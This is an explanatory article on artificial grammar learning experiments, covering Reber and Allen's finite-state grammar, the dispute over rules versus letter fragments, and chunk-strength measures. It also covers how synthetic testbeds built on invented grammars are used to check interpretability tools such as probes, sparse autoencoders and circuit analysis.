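# Artificial grammar learning and the design of synthetic testbeds for neural network interpretability

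## What are artificial grammar experiments and synthetic testbeds?

An artificial grammar is an invented set of rules that allows some strings of symbols and forbids all others. Since the 1960s, psychologists have trained people on strings that obey such rules, then asked them to judge new strings to infer what they had learned. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, do something similar with synthetic testbeds. These are artificial tasks, datasets or models, such as a network trained on an invented language, that researchers use to check methods for looking inside networks. Because the researchers built the testbed, they know something about it in advance and can compare a method's results with that knowledge.

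In both procedures, the experimenter writes the rules and the learner sees only examples. The experimenter then uses the learner's answers, and also the numbers inside it if it is a network, to infer what it has learned.

### Experiments with people

In the early 1950s the psychologist George Miller wanted to study how people learn a language, but thought that watching them in ordinary life gave researchers too little control. With an invented language, he could set the difficulty himself. Project Grammarama began at Stanford in the summer of 1957, when Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky started working together on simple rule systems that Chomsky called finite-state grammars. According to *L'apprentissage implicite* (Nicolas, 1996), a history and critique of the field, they reasoned that nobody memorises every sentence in a language, so learners must pick up rules. Miller supposed that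 learners did this by forming and testing hypotheses. Both men knew that their grammars fell well short of the grammar of a natural language, but thought the two similar enough to be worth studying. Miller published only one experimental paper from the project, in 1958. It showed that people memorise strings more easily when the strings follow a grammar, even if nobody has taught them its rules.

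Arthur Reber, then a student at Brown University, met Miller at Harvard in the early 1960s. He took up the method but doubted the theory that children learn to speak by consciously testing hypotheses. He therefore made the grammars more complicated and hid the experiment's purpose by presenting it as a memory test. In one of the experiments he published in 1967, people memorized strings of consonants generated by a grammar. They then saw 44 new strings, half of them from the same grammar, and had to say which ones followed the rules. They classified 79 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

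Hundreds of later experiments followed this outline. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) describe a well-documented one in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*. They told volunteers at Oxford "This is a simple memory experiment" and showed them a set of 20 strings of three to six letters six times, with each string displayed for five seconds. The volunteers learned only afterwards that a complex set of rules had determined the order of the letters. They then judged twice whether each of 50 further strings was grammatical. Half of the strings were, and the volunteers got 65 per cent of their judgements right. A second group, who had also studied ungrammatical strings displayed in red, got 60 per cent right. Results in this field mostly fall between 60 and 80 per cent, clearly above chance but far from mastery.

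### A grammar drawn as arrows

The Oxford experiment used a grammar that Reber and Rhianon Allen had introduced in 1978 and that several other laboratories adopted. It is a finite-state grammar, which one can draw as a set of states joined by labelled arrows. Nicolas compares this drawing to a road map in which the states are towns, the arrows are one-way roads, and each road has a letter. A traveller who writes down the letter of every road taken from the start to an exit produces a grammatical string. The traveller doesn't need to remember the journey, because the roads available depend only on the current town. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, likewise define the corresponding machine as one whose next state depends only on its current state and current symbol.

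Reber and Allen's grammar has five letters (M, R, T, V and X) and ten arrows. With the names A to D for its inner states, it looks like this:

| State | Arrows leaving it | May the string end here? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M to A; V to B | No |
| A | T back to A; V to C | No |
| B | X to A; X to D | No |
| C | R to B; T to the exit | Yes |
| D | R back to D; M to the exit | Yes |

The path that produces MTTV follows the arrow M from the start to A, then goes twice around the arrow T, which leads from A back to A. The arrow V then leads to C, where a string may end.

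VXVT starts with the other arrow out of the start, labelled V, which leads to B. Two arrows labelled X leave B, and this string follows the one to A. From there, V leads to C, and T leads from C to the exit. A longer string can follow R from C back to B, then X, V and T to the exit, giving VXVRXVT. Since a path can repeat such loops without limit, the grammar allows infinitely many strings, though experimenters use only short ones.

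MXVT differs from VXVT only in its first letter, but it is ungrammatical. M leads to state A, where the only allowed next letters are T and V, so the string fails at its second letter, X.

### Why success looked like unconscious rule learning

Perruchet's (2008) survey, *Implicit Learning*, reports that a vast number of studies have confirmed that people in these experiments sort new strings better than chance but cannot state the rules that produced them. Reber proposed that they had absorbed the rules without knowing it, and he coined the term "implicit learning" for this process.

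Because the test strings were new, Reber held that memory of the studied strings could not explain the correct answers and that people must have mastered the rules. The instructions had not mentioned any rules, so people had no reason to look for them, and when asked afterwards, they could not say what the rules were. This fits the usual definition of unconscious knowledge as knowledge that shows only in how someone performs a task, while the person is unaware of using it (Augusto, 2011, *Unconscious knowledge*).

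Further experiments seemed to support Reber. In 1976 he found that people who had memorised the strings classified new ones better than people told to search for rules, although Dulany, Carlson and Dewey looked for the same difference in 1984 and did not find it. In 1980 Allen and Reber retested participants from two years earlier. They could still tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones without further practice, although nine in ten believed they were guessing. These findings were attractive because of the parallel with language. Children learn to speak grammatically without being able to state a grammar, mostly by hearing correct sentences rather than by having their errors pointed out.

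The first step of the argument, which infers from correct answers on new strings that people have learned the rules, is the weak one. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, saw that a mistake there would also undermine the conclusion about consciousness. If people classify strings using simpler knowledge, they can't state the rules because they never learned them, and their failure to do so is not evidence of unconscious knowledge. They might have been able to describe the simpler knowledge perfectly well if the interviewer had asked about it. Whether that knowledge consists of fragments of strings or whole remembered examples became the main dispute in the field.

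### Experiments with networks

Today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of symbols and outputs a probability for every symbol that could come next. It turns each symbol into a list of numbers and then passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into each list, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. The list that the network computes at one layer for one position is called an activation. Nobody enters any rules during training, which consists of running the network on many sequences and adjusting its internal weights slightly each time to give the symbol that actually came next a higher probability.

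Suppose a researcher trains a small transformer on strings from Reber and Allen's grammar. After MTTV the string has reached state C, so an ideal network would divide its probability among R, T and the end of the string and give none to M, V or X. The researcher can inspect every activation in the network, whereas a psychologist has only people's answers to work from. But the activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and researchers need tools to interpret them.

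The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations. With this grammar, the property might be whether the string could end at the current letter, which is true after MTTV and false after MTT. The researcher records activations at many points in many strings, labels each one yes or no, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the answer, though the network may not use it.

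A probe finds only properties that the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid this limit. It is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set. In a common version, it scores every feature, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the others to zero. Each feature has its own list of numbers. The autoencoder multiplies each remaining feature's list by its score and adds up the results to approximate the original activation. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is active and try to say what it stands for. The features are often easier to interpret than a language model's individual neurons, which tend to respond to many unrelated things.

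Circuit analysis studies how a network produces a particular behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that the researcher claims carries out the behaviour. The researcher tests this claim with a causal intervention, changing an activation or switching off a component and observing how the output changes. For example, in *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories, with only eight neurons in each layer's feed-forward network able to be active at a time. Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to "eat". They ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and assembled a circuit of eleven neurons.

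Two measurements support it. When the researchers set every neuron outside the circuit to zero, the model kept 95 per cent of its original probability for "eat", but when they set only the circuit's eleven neurons to zero, it kept 20 per cent. One of the eleven responded to hunger. Setting it to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, the researchers found circuits of no more than 50 neurons that passed the first test.

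Researchers can do little more than make such measurements in an ordinary language model. Nobody knows the true circuit, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, and nobody can tell whether a sparse autoencoder's features are units that the model computes with or products of the autoencoder itself. English also has no complete list of rules. Researchers therefore train models on invented languages. Because they wrote the grammar, they can tell whether any string is grammatical and which symbols may follow at any point in a string. They can generate as much text as they like, decide exactly which strings the model sees in training and keep others back for testing. The models can also be small enough to train many times.

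Korznikov and colleagues object that models of hand-made tasks do not process natural language, so it is unclear how far findings about them apply to real systems. They try to address this with a model that processes natural text but still has known parts. Knowing the grammar that generated the training strings is also different from knowing how a network trained on them works, and testbeds differ in which kind of knowledge they provide.

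### Right answers without the rule

A person could score well on the 50 test strings in the Oxford experiment while knowing very little about the grammar. Every grammatical string begins with M or V, while eight of the 25 ungrammatical ones begin with some other letter. A person who accepted every string beginning with M or V and rejected the rest would classify 33 of the 50 correctly, or 66 per cent, one point above the volunteers' average. Accepting only strings beginning with MT, MV or VX would raise the score to 76 per cent. The volunteers' average therefore does not show that they knew more than these simple rules. Dienes and colleagues found that they did by asking them separately which letters could come next after a given beginning. The volunteers beat chance at all six positions in the string.

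Sometimes the substitute is much harder to spot. Perruchet describes a 1990 experiment in which McGeorge and Burton had people do arithmetic on four-digit numbers that each contained exactly one 3. Afterwards, people saw pairs of numbers and had to pick the one they had seen before. Both numbers were new, but people tended to pick the one with a 3, although they could report nothing relevant about that digit. This looked like unconscious learning of a rule, but five years later Wright and Burton noticed that repeated digits are rarer in numbers with exactly one 3, because only the other three digits can repeat. At least part of people's success came from avoiding numbers with repeated digits. *Information theory and artificial grammar learning* makes a similar but more general claim about grammars, that people's judgements of a string are predicted by its local redundancy (roughly, how predictable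 neighbouring letters are from one another) and not by whether it is grammatical.

A transformer trained on Reber and Allen's grammar would raise the same difficulty more sharply. In that grammar, the last two symbols always determine what may come next, if the start of the string counts as a symbol. After VR only X can come; after XR the string may continue with R or M, or end. A probe that seems to detect whether the string could end may therefore be detecting only the last two letters. A network that had merely stored a list of what can follow each pair would make no mistakes on strings of any length, so no test string made of the grammar's five letters could distinguish it from a network that tracked the states. Such a list might be seen as the grammar in another form or as a substitute for it.

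## Do people learn the rules or fragments of the strings?

VRRRM breaks the rules of Reber and Allen's grammar, even though strings may begin with V and the pairs VR, RR and RM all occur in grammatical strings. VR never occurs at the beginning, because an initial V leads to state B, where the only possible next letter is X. Someone who had learned the grammar would reject VRRRM, but someone who had learned only which letters can appear next to each other would accept it. By the end of the 1980s psychologists had proposed four accounts of what people learn in these experiments, and strings like this help distinguish them.

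### Four accounts

Reber held that people learn the grammar itself. If they do, they should reject VRRRM about as readily as a string containing a letter pair that never occurs, since both break the rules.

In 1978 the psychologist Lee Brooks proposed that people don't learn rules. They remember whole study strings, or exemplars, and accept a new string if it closely resembles one of them. Someone who remembered the grammatical string VXRRM might accept VRRRM, which differs by one letter. To test this, researchers varied a string's resemblance to the study strings independently of whether it was grammatical. Perruchet and Pacteau saw the results as qualified support. They thought comparison with remembered strings could explain most of people's performance only when people had studied a few strings many times.

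Later versions of Brooks's account are harder to test. Perruchet, Vinter and colleagues (2002) point out in *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning* that these versions allow people to store parts of strings and to compare a new string with several memories at once. Storing fragments then counts as one way of storing examples.

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey argued in 1984 that people consciously use many "microrules", each of which covers only a few cases and is sometimes wrong. They asked participants to underline the part of a test string that made it grammatical, or to cross out the part that made it ungrammatical. They assembled a small grammar for each person from these marks, and the grammars predicted people's judgements with no significant remainder. This result is hard to reconcile with Reber's and Brooks's assumption that people deal with strings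 as wholes. But the marks don't show which rule a person used. Someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may believe that T is never allowed, that it can't be the fourth letter, or that R can't come before it.

Perruchet and Pacteau suggested, more specifically, that people mainly learn which pairs of letters are allowed, regardless of their position in the string, and which letters can come first and last. They got the idea from Reber's own laboratory, where participants often mentioned letter pairs when describing what they knew. On this account, people should accept VRRRM.

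### Training people on pairs alone

Perruchet and Pacteau tested their proposal in three experiments with 264 first-year psychology students, using Reber and Allen's grammar and 20 study strings from Dulany and colleagues. The students studied a printed list for ten minutes. In the first two experiments, they then went through test strings, one every five seconds, and crossed out those that seemed ungrammatical.

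The first experiment had 89 students. Of these, 59 studied whole strings, about half of them with instructions to look for rules. The other 30 studied only a list of 51 letter pairs, in which each pair was about as common as in the strings. XV, for example, made up 6 of the 82 pairs in the strings, so it appeared four times in the list. Nobody could work out the grammar from such a list, because it doesn't show which pair may follow which.

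All the students then judged the same 50 strings twice. Those who had studied strings got 63.3 per cent right with ordinary memory instructions and 60.2 per cent when told to look for rules, a difference that could be due to chance. The pairs group got 57.2 per cent, better than guessing but reliably worse than the others.

Eight of the ungrammatical strings, however, began with a letter other than M or V. Students who had studied strings could easily reject these, but those who had studied a list of separate pairs had no information about first letters. Perruchet and Pacteau therefore excluded those strings, which removed 16 of the 100 judgements. On the other 84, the string groups averaged 59.3 per cent and the pairs group 61.0 per cent, with no reliable difference.

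The exclusion left 50 judgements of grammatical strings and only 34 of ungrammatical ones, so a student who accepted every string would have scored 60 per cent. Perruchet and Pacteau corrected for this by taking the percentage of ungrammatical strings each student rejected and subtracting the percentage of grammatical strings the student rejected. This difference averages zero for anyone who guesses, however often they accept strings. It was 17.2 for the string groups and 18.3 for the pairs group, so students trained on strings and on pairs still performed about equally.

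The pairs group had an advantage because the researchers told them before the test that half the strings consisted entirely of pairs from the list and that the other half contained new combinations. The other students had to find their own basis for judging. The experiment therefore shows that knowledge of pairs is enough to produce the usual scores, but it does not show that people who study whole strings rely on that knowledge.

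It also exposed a weakness in the test, which Dulany and colleagues had used before. Someone who knew only all the legal pairs and first letters would have classified 49 of the 50 strings correctly, missing only VRRRM, so a high score was hardly evidence of knowing the grammar.

### Legal pairs in illegal places

The second experiment used many more strings like VRRRM. Of its 72 test strings, 24 were grammatical. Another 24, such as MXVT, contained a pair of letters that never occurs in grammatical strings, and the other 24 contained a legal pair in the wrong place. MTTVX is one of these, since VX occurs only at the beginning of grammatical strings. All the ungrammatical strings had acceptable first and last letters.

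Of the 117 students, 56 studied the usual strings and 61 studied the same letters in random order. Perruchet and Pacteau included the second group because Dulany and colleagues had found that people could score above 50 per cent without having seen any grammatical strings.

| What made the string ungrammatical | Difference score, memory instructions | Difference score, told to look for rules |
|---|---|---|
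| A pair that never occurs | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| A legal pair in the wrong place | 7.3 | 6.8 |

The students who had studied random strings scored close to zero throughout.

People did better than these controls on misplaced pairs, contrary to Perruchet and Pacteau's prediction. People had learned a little about position, apparently mostly about the beginnings of strings. The average difference score was 14.0 when the misplaced pair came first and 5.5 when it came later, although the strings also differed in other ways, such as length.

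The gap between the two kinds of string is a problem for Reber, because the grammar forbids both. A defender could reply that people learn only part of the grammar in ten minutes of study, and that they learn the pairs first. But knowledge of some trigrams, without a grammar, would be enough to explain the small success with misplaced pairs. Every misplaced pair in this grammar also creates an illegal run of three symbols, counting the start of the string as a symbol. For example, MTTVX contains the illegal run TVX.

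### Predicting judgements from recognised pairs

In the third experiment, 58 students studied the strings and then rated all 25 pairs that the five letters can form, from 1 (sure the pair had not occurred) to 6 (sure it had). Pairs from the strings averaged 4.4 and new pairs 3.3. Only three pairs from the strings scored below the highest-rated new pair, and they were the three that had occurred least often.

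Perruchet and Pacteau used each student's ratings to simulate a judge who rejects any string containing an unrecognised pair. They first counted pairs rated 1 or 2 as unrecognised. If the simulated judge then rejected fewer than a quarter of the strings, they also counted pairs rated 3.

On the test from the first experiment, again excluding strings that began with an illegal letter, the simulated judges had an average difference score of 18.9, compared with 17.2 for the real students. On the strings with illegal pairs from the second experiment, the simulated judges scored 18.5 and the real students 19.6. The researchers did not simulate judgements of misplaced pairs, since a judge who knows only pairs has no way to reject them.

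Reber objected that the researchers had chosen the cutoff to make the simulation fit. They replied that they had chosen it to match how many strings people rejected, not how often people were right. That answers the objection that they fitted the accuracy scores directly, but they were still comparing averages, and those averages came from different groups of people. A simulated judge could have the same average as the students while accepting different strings.

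The ratings weaken the case for unconscious knowledge, because people who can't describe a grammar can often say which pairs they have seen. But Perruchet and Pacteau admitted that some correct ratings might come from a vague sense of familiarity, which would hardly count as conscious knowledge of the pairs.

### Are fragments themselves abstract rules?

One of Reber's results seemed to show that even people's knowledge of letter pairs came from the grammar. In 1977, he and Lewis asked people to rearrange scrambled letters into grammatical strings. The frequencies of letter pairs in the solutions barely correlated with those in the study strings (0.04) but correlated strongly with those in the full set of strings the grammar could produce (0.72). Reber concluded that people had grasped the structure behind the examples.

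Perruchet and Pacteau found two simpler explanations. First, pair frequencies had about a ninth as much variance in the study strings as in the full set, and low variance makes a high correlation hard to obtain. Second, the scrambled letters came from grammatical strings that people had not studied, so letters that were rare in the study strings were common in the puzzles. This pushed the solutions towards the frequencies of the full set. Perruchet and Pacteau knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment, and they could not test the point with their own materials because the two sets of frequencies were too similar.

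The psychologist Robert Mathews raised a different objection in 1990. He argued, without disputing the findings, that a rule is abstract if it covers more than one possible string. For example, "A grammatical string may begin with CVC" is abstract because it covers many strings. By that standard, people who learn fragments are learning abstract rules. Mathews added that people acquire richer knowledge when the grammar is more complex and they study for longer.

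Perruchet and Pacteau (1991) replied in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar* that this definition leaves out how people acquire the knowledge. For them, abstraction means taking in a string as a whole and then analysing it to extract what it shares with others. Someone who reads a row of consonants a few letters at a time and remembers some of the pieces has only failed to put them together, which they did not count as abstraction. They also pointed out that longer study had mainly taught people more pairs and triples of letters and where in the string these belong.

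Under Mathews's definition, almost any knowledge that applies to several new strings is abstract, so the word no longer distinguishes Reber's account from its rivals. Perruchet and Pacteau's definition does distinguish them, but applying it requires knowing how people took in the strings, and Perruchet and Pacteau conceded that direct evidence on this was lacking. They also accepted that people probably do some abstraction when they succeed with strings made from new letters, though perhaps only during the test and by conscious reasoning.

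### How chunks might form

In 1990, Emile Servan-Schreiber and John Anderson proposed competitive chunking to explain which fragments people remember and how they use them. They also wrote a program that simulated people learning an artificial grammar. *Classification of Dot Patterns with Competitive Chunking* (Servan-Schreiber, 1990) gives the details of the mechanism.

A chunk is a unit in memory made of smaller chunks. Each time the program uses a chunk, the chunk's strength rises by one, and each of these increases then fades separately. A use T steps ago contributes T^(−d) to the current strength, where d is between 0 and 1 and sets the speed of forgetting. With d at 0.5, a chunk used one step ago and four steps ago has a strength of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

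When the program meets a string such as MTVR, it looks for stored chunks that match parts of it. A matching chunk comes to mind with a probability that depends on its support s, which is the combined strength of its parts:

probability = (1 − e^(−cs)) / (1 + e^(−cs))

The constant c sets how easily chunks come to mind. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson used a value of 0.5, which gives a chunk with a support of 1.5 a 0.36 probability of coming to mind and a chunk with a support of 6 a probability of 0.91.

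The retrieved chunks compete, and the strongest wins. The losing chunks gain no strength and continue to fade. If MT wins, the overlapping chunk TV is no longer available because the T is already taken. The program then processes the string again as (MT)VR. It may go on to group it as (MT)(VR) and finally as a single chunk, ((MT)(VR)). If it can group no further during study and two or more pieces remain, it may join two of them into a new chunk with a strength of one.

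The string's familiarity is e^(1−n), where n is the number of pieces left at the end. A string reduced to one chunk has a familiarity of 1, a string left in two pieces has 0.37, and a string left as four separate letters has 0.05. In the test, the program tends to accept strings that are more familiar than the recent average. Grammatical strings usually score higher because they contain the same fragments as the study strings, even though the program stores none of the grammar's states or arrows.

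Some fragments are more useful than others. Perruchet and colleagues illustrate this with another grammar, which generates SVDRT and HFVDX. A learner who cuts these into SV, DRT, HF and DX can recombine the pieces into SVDX and HFVDRT, both of which are grammatical. A learner who instead cuts them into SVD, RT, HF and VDX can build only ungrammatical strings, such as HFRT. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson tested whether this matters by putting spaces between groups of letters in the study strings. People judged new strings more accurately when the spaces marked useful groups. People who saw no spaces did about as well as those who saw useful groups, perhaps because they had found similar groups themselves.

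To observe the groups directly, Perruchet and colleagues asked 78 students to mark with slashes where they would pause when reading 36 strings aloud. The students did this before and after working with the strings for ten minutes. The average length of their groups stayed at 2.8 letters, but the number of different groups fell from 38.5 to 35.5. The students reused the same groups more often afterwards, whether they had memorised the strings, matched copies of them or searched for rules.

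This result supports chunking but not the version in which chunks keep growing until they cover whole strings. Perruchet and colleagues preferred a program called PARSER, which at first groups neighbouring letters at random. Groups that recur gain strength and guide how PARSER divides later strings. The others fade or suffer interference from similar groups. PARSER also reused more groups after practice, although it improved faster than the students. However, longer chunks might still form with more than ten minutes of practice.

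### Chunks or probabilities?

People might also learn how likely one symbol is to follow another without storing any units. This idea comes largely from statistical learning research on how infants find words in speech. In 1996 Saffran and colleagues played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made of invented three-syllable words, with no pauses between them. Afterwards, the infants could distinguish the words from other combinations of syllables. Within a word, each syllable strongly predicted the next, but several syllables could follow the end of a word. The infants could have used these transitional probabilities to find the word boundaries, or they could have remembered groups of syllables that recurred. *Implicit learning and statistical learning* (Perruchet and Pacton, 2006) presents this research and the older work on implicit learning as two approaches to one phenomenon.

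The two explanations usually predict the same behaviour, so researchers have looked for cases where they differ. *TRACX* (French, Addyman and Mareschal, 2011) used the difference between forward and backward probabilities. In written French, only about 3 per cent of the letters that follow an E are Zs, so the forward probability of EZ is low. But 84 per cent of the letters before a Z are Es, so its backward probability is high. A learner that remembers pairs it has seen together can easily treat EZ as a unit, while one that only predicts the next letter has little reason to.

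Perruchet and Desaulty showed in 2008 that adults can use backward probabilities to find words in a stream of syllables, and Pelucchi and colleagues found the same ability in infants a year later. French and colleagues then compared two neural networks on such material. A standard simple recurrent network, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence, failed, but their own network, TRACX, succeeded.

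TRACX learns to reproduce its input instead of predicting what comes next. *Five Ways in Which Computational Modeling Can Help Advance Cognitive Science* (Zuidema, French and colleagues, 2019) explains the principle with a later version, TRACX2. The network receives two neighbouring items, compresses them into one internal pattern and reconstructs both from it. A small reconstruction error means that the two items have occurred together many times in the input, regardless of which one predicts the other. The network then keeps most of the compressed pattern and combines it with the next item, so that longer chunks can form. If the error is large, it discards most of the pattern and starts again from the latest item.

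The test rules out a learner that relies only on forward prediction. It doesn't rule out one that tracks probabilities in both directions.

In *Two ways of learning associations*, Boucher and Dienes (2003) trained people on strings in which N followed D twice as often as V did. A network that predicts the next letter should learn to favour DN over DV, whereas competitive chunking stores the two pairs separately, so both should seem familiar. In a test using only grammatical strings, a score of 50 per cent meant no preference and a lower score meant a preference for the more common pairs. Nine people averaged 51.4 per cent. Nine others averaged 58.9 per cent on an ordinary test, so the training had taught people something about the pairs. Boucher and Dienes also ran 600 simple recurrent networks with a wide range of settings, and none matched people on both tests, although competitive chunking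 did.

Chunking also predicts that people notice the parts less once they have learned the whole, much as English speakers rarely notice "break" and "fast" in "breakfast". In a 2009 experiment by Giroux and Rey, adults listened to an artificial language for either two or ten minutes. Those who listened longer recognised whole words better than fragments that crossed word boundaries, and the extra time did not improve their recognition of the fragments. PARSER predicts this pattern, while a simple recurrent network does not.

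People may not always form chunks, however. In *Chunking or not chunking?*, Franco and Destrebecqz (2012) had students touch a dot that jumped between positions on a screen in fixed sequences of three. With longer pauses between sequences, the students could later reject both combinations that had never occurred and combinations that straddled two sequences, as a chunk learner would. With equal pauses throughout, they had trouble rejecting the straddling combinations, which suggests that they were following probabilities. But the experiments had only twelve and ten participants. Franco and Destrebecqz also report the main difference in the second experiment as significant, although it falls just short of the usual threshold even in a one-sided test (t = 1.57, with 78 degrees of freedom).

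### How far the dispute was settled

The evidence against Reber's original inference that people learn the rules is strong. Boucher and Dienes judged that most of what people learn under the usual conditions consists of chunks of two or three letters. Knowlton and Squire used the frequency of such chunks in training to define a measure called chunk strength, which predicts many of people's judgements.

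Fragments don't explain everything, though. Perruchet and colleagues acknowledged in 2002 that the equal scores of 1990 had depended on a test in which the position of pairs hardly mattered. By then Gomez and Schvaneveldt had shown that people who study whole strings learn where fragments belong, which people trained on separate pairs cannot do. Boucher and Dienes noted that the frequencies of pairs and triples don't fully explain people's judgements, particularly after long training. In one set of data, position or runs of four letters explained the rest.

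Pothos (2007), in *Theories of artificial grammar learning*, reviewed the competing theories and found no satisfactory consensus after five decades of research. Pothos recommended defining knowledge of rules independently of frequency, and contrasting it with similarity to particular examples and with knowledge of which items occur together. In the wider field of statistical learning, Conway (2020), in *How does the brain learn environmental structure?*, still found no clear consensus on the underlying mechanisms.

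One reason may be that most of these experiments compare group averages. Visser, Raijmakers and Pothos, in *Individual Strategies in Artificial Grammar Learning*, argue that no compelling conclusion is possible without analysing individual learners' strategies. The members of a group that averages 60 per cent might all know a few letter pairs, or some might remember whole strings while others check only the first letter.

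## How can test strings separate a rule from surface statistics?

A grammatical test string follows the same arrows as the study strings, so it usually repeats many of their letter pairs and triples. Experimenters often make an ungrammatical string by changing one letter in a grammatical one. A change in the middle replaces two pairs and up to three triples, and the new ones tend not to have appeared in training. Someone who accepts familiar-looking strings will therefore do well. To find out whether people know anything more, researchers need grammatical strings made of rare fragments and ungrammatical strings made of common ones.

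### Measuring how familiar a string is

Chunk strength puts a number on this familiarity. Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information*, calculate it by averaging over all the pairs and triples in a test string:

chunk strength = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / k

Here k is the number of pairs and triples in the string, and each c is the number of times one of them occurred in the training strings. A string of n letters has n − 1 pairs and n − 2 triples, so k is 2n − 3.

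Suppose people study only four strings from Reber and Allen's grammar: MTV, MTTV, VXVT and VXRM. The new string MTVT is grammatical. Its pairs MT and TV each occurred twice in training, and VT occurred once. Its triple MTV occurred once, and TVT never did. These counts add up to 6, which divided by the five fragments gives a chunk strength of 1.2. Changing the second letter to X makes the ungrammatical string MXVT. Its fragments MX and MXV are new and the other three occurred once each, so the chunk strength falls to 0.6.

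With some care, an experimenter can break this connection:

| Test string | Grammatical? | Chunk strength |
|---|---|---|
| MTVT | Yes | 1.2 |
| VXTV | Yes | 0.8 |
| MTVX | No | 1.4 |
| MXVT | No | 0.6 |

The grammatical and ungrammatical strings now both have an average chunk strength of 1.0. Someone who accepted only the strings above 1.0 would accept MTVT and MTVX, reject the others, and be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

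### Crossing grammaticality with familiarity

Knowlton and Squire first used this measure in 1994 to re-examine the evidence for Brooks's exemplar account. In experiments by McAndrews and Moscovitch in 1985 and by Vokey and Brooks in 1992, both grammaticality and similarity to a particular study string had seemed to affect people's judgements. But a test string that closely resembles a study string also shares most of its fragments, and Knowlton and Squire showed that the similar test strings did contain more of the common fragments. When they matched similar and dissimilar strings for chunk strength, the effect of similarity disappeared. Their grammatical strings still had more common fragments than the ungrammatical ones, so the experiment could not show whether people also knew rules.

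They addressed that question in the first experiment of their 1996 paper. The participants were 18 ordinary people, aged 64 on average, and 11 patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampal region or the diencephalon, deeper in the brain. The patients had great difficulty consciously remembering recent events. If they could classify strings as well as other people, classification probably did not depend on that kind of memory.

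All participants saw 23 grammatical strings for three seconds each, wrote each one down from memory with up to three attempts, and then repeated the whole set. Five minutes later, researchers told them that the strings followed complex rules and asked them to judge 32 new strings by "gut feeling". Half of the new strings were grammatical, and half of each kind had high chunk strength. Average chunk strength was 7.2 for grammatical strings and 7.0 for ungrammatical ones.

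| Test strings (8 of each) | Accepted by ordinary participants | Accepted by patients |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, high chunk strength | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Grammatical, low chunk strength | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Ungrammatical, high chunk strength | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Ungrammatical, low chunk strength | 28.1% | 30.7% |

People accepted grammatical strings more often than ungrammatical ones, even though chunk strength was almost equal. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn both something abstract about the rules and which fragments are common, and that they learn both without conscious memory. In a later experiment, patients recognised fragments from the study strings less accurately than other people did (57.7 against 67.4 per cent correct), which suggests that they were not classifying strings by consciously recalling fragments.

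Being grammatical made much more difference to strings with low chunk strength, though. Among these, ordinary participants accepted 34 percentage points more of the grammatical strings than of the ungrammatical ones. Among strings with high chunk strength, the difference was only 10 points, and for the patients it was 5. Knowlton and Squire took this to mean that the rules matter most, since people accepted grammatical strings whatever their fragments were like. But people who knew the rules should also have rejected ungrammatical strings made of common fragments, and the participants accepted more than half of those. The low-strength ungrammatical strings may have had some other noticeable flaw.

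Knowlton and Squire checked whether people reject illegal fragments more readily than misplaced ones, as in Perruchet and Pacteau's second experiment. Ordinary participants accepted 25 per cent of the low-strength strings with an illegal fragment and 42 per cent of those with a misplaced one. For high-strength strings, the figures were 43 and 60 per cent. Both the kind of error and chunk strength therefore affected acceptance. Knowlton and Squire also conceded that people might have learned runs of more than three letters, or found some fragments more memorable than others.

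### Cues that remained in the balanced strings

Chunk strength is an average, so a string with one pair that never occurred in training and several very common pairs can have the same chunk strength as a string of moderately common pairs. In *Learning artificial grammars*, Kinder and Assmann (2000) object that people in the 1996 experiment might simply have rejected strings that contained new fragments. Their text says that the grammatical strings had more of these fragments, which is probably a slip, since the objection only works if the ungrammatical strings had more.

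Meulemans and Van der Linden removed this cue in 1997 by using test strings in which every pair and triple had occurred in training. People's judgements followed chunk strength after they had studied a small set of strings. After they had studied 125 different strings, their judgements followed grammaticality, and chunk strength no longer had an effect. Meulemans and Van der Linden concluded that people rely on fragments at first but become sensitive to the underlying rules if they see enough varied examples.

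In a comment published in 1999, Johnstone and Shanks found another cue in the same strings. The grammatical ones contained more fragments in positions where those fragments had occurred during training. The four invented test strings above have a similar flaw. MTVT and VXTV begin with a pair that begins a study string and end with a pair that ends one. MTVX ends with VX, but no study string ends that way, and MXVT begins with MX, but no study string begins that way. A person who checked only the first and last pairs would judge all four strings correctly, although the average chunk strengths are equal.

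Instead of trying to balance every cue, Johnstone and Shanks recorded many properties of each test string. They then used multiple regression to estimate how strongly each property predicted a person's answers when the others stayed the same. People relied mainly on whether fragments were in new positions.

*Does complexity matter?* (Schiff and Katan, 2014) also measures how much practice people had with the rules themselves. For each test string, Schiff and Katan counted how often the training strings had used each arrow on its path, added up the counts and divided by the number of letters. The path for VXVRM had five arrows and an exit, which the 125 training strings had used 64, 33, 17, 45, 19 and 39 times. The total of 217, divided by five letters, gives 43.4. Unlike a yes-or-no label for grammaticality, this measure allows for degrees of rule knowledge. But a frequently used arrow also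 produces frequent letters and fragments, so this measure is hard to separate from chunk strength too.

Kinder and Assmann then repeated both disputed experiments, with 20 students in each. They kept the original strings but replaced a few letters to avoid German abbreviations. The students answered on a six-point scale from "surely correct" to "surely incorrect".

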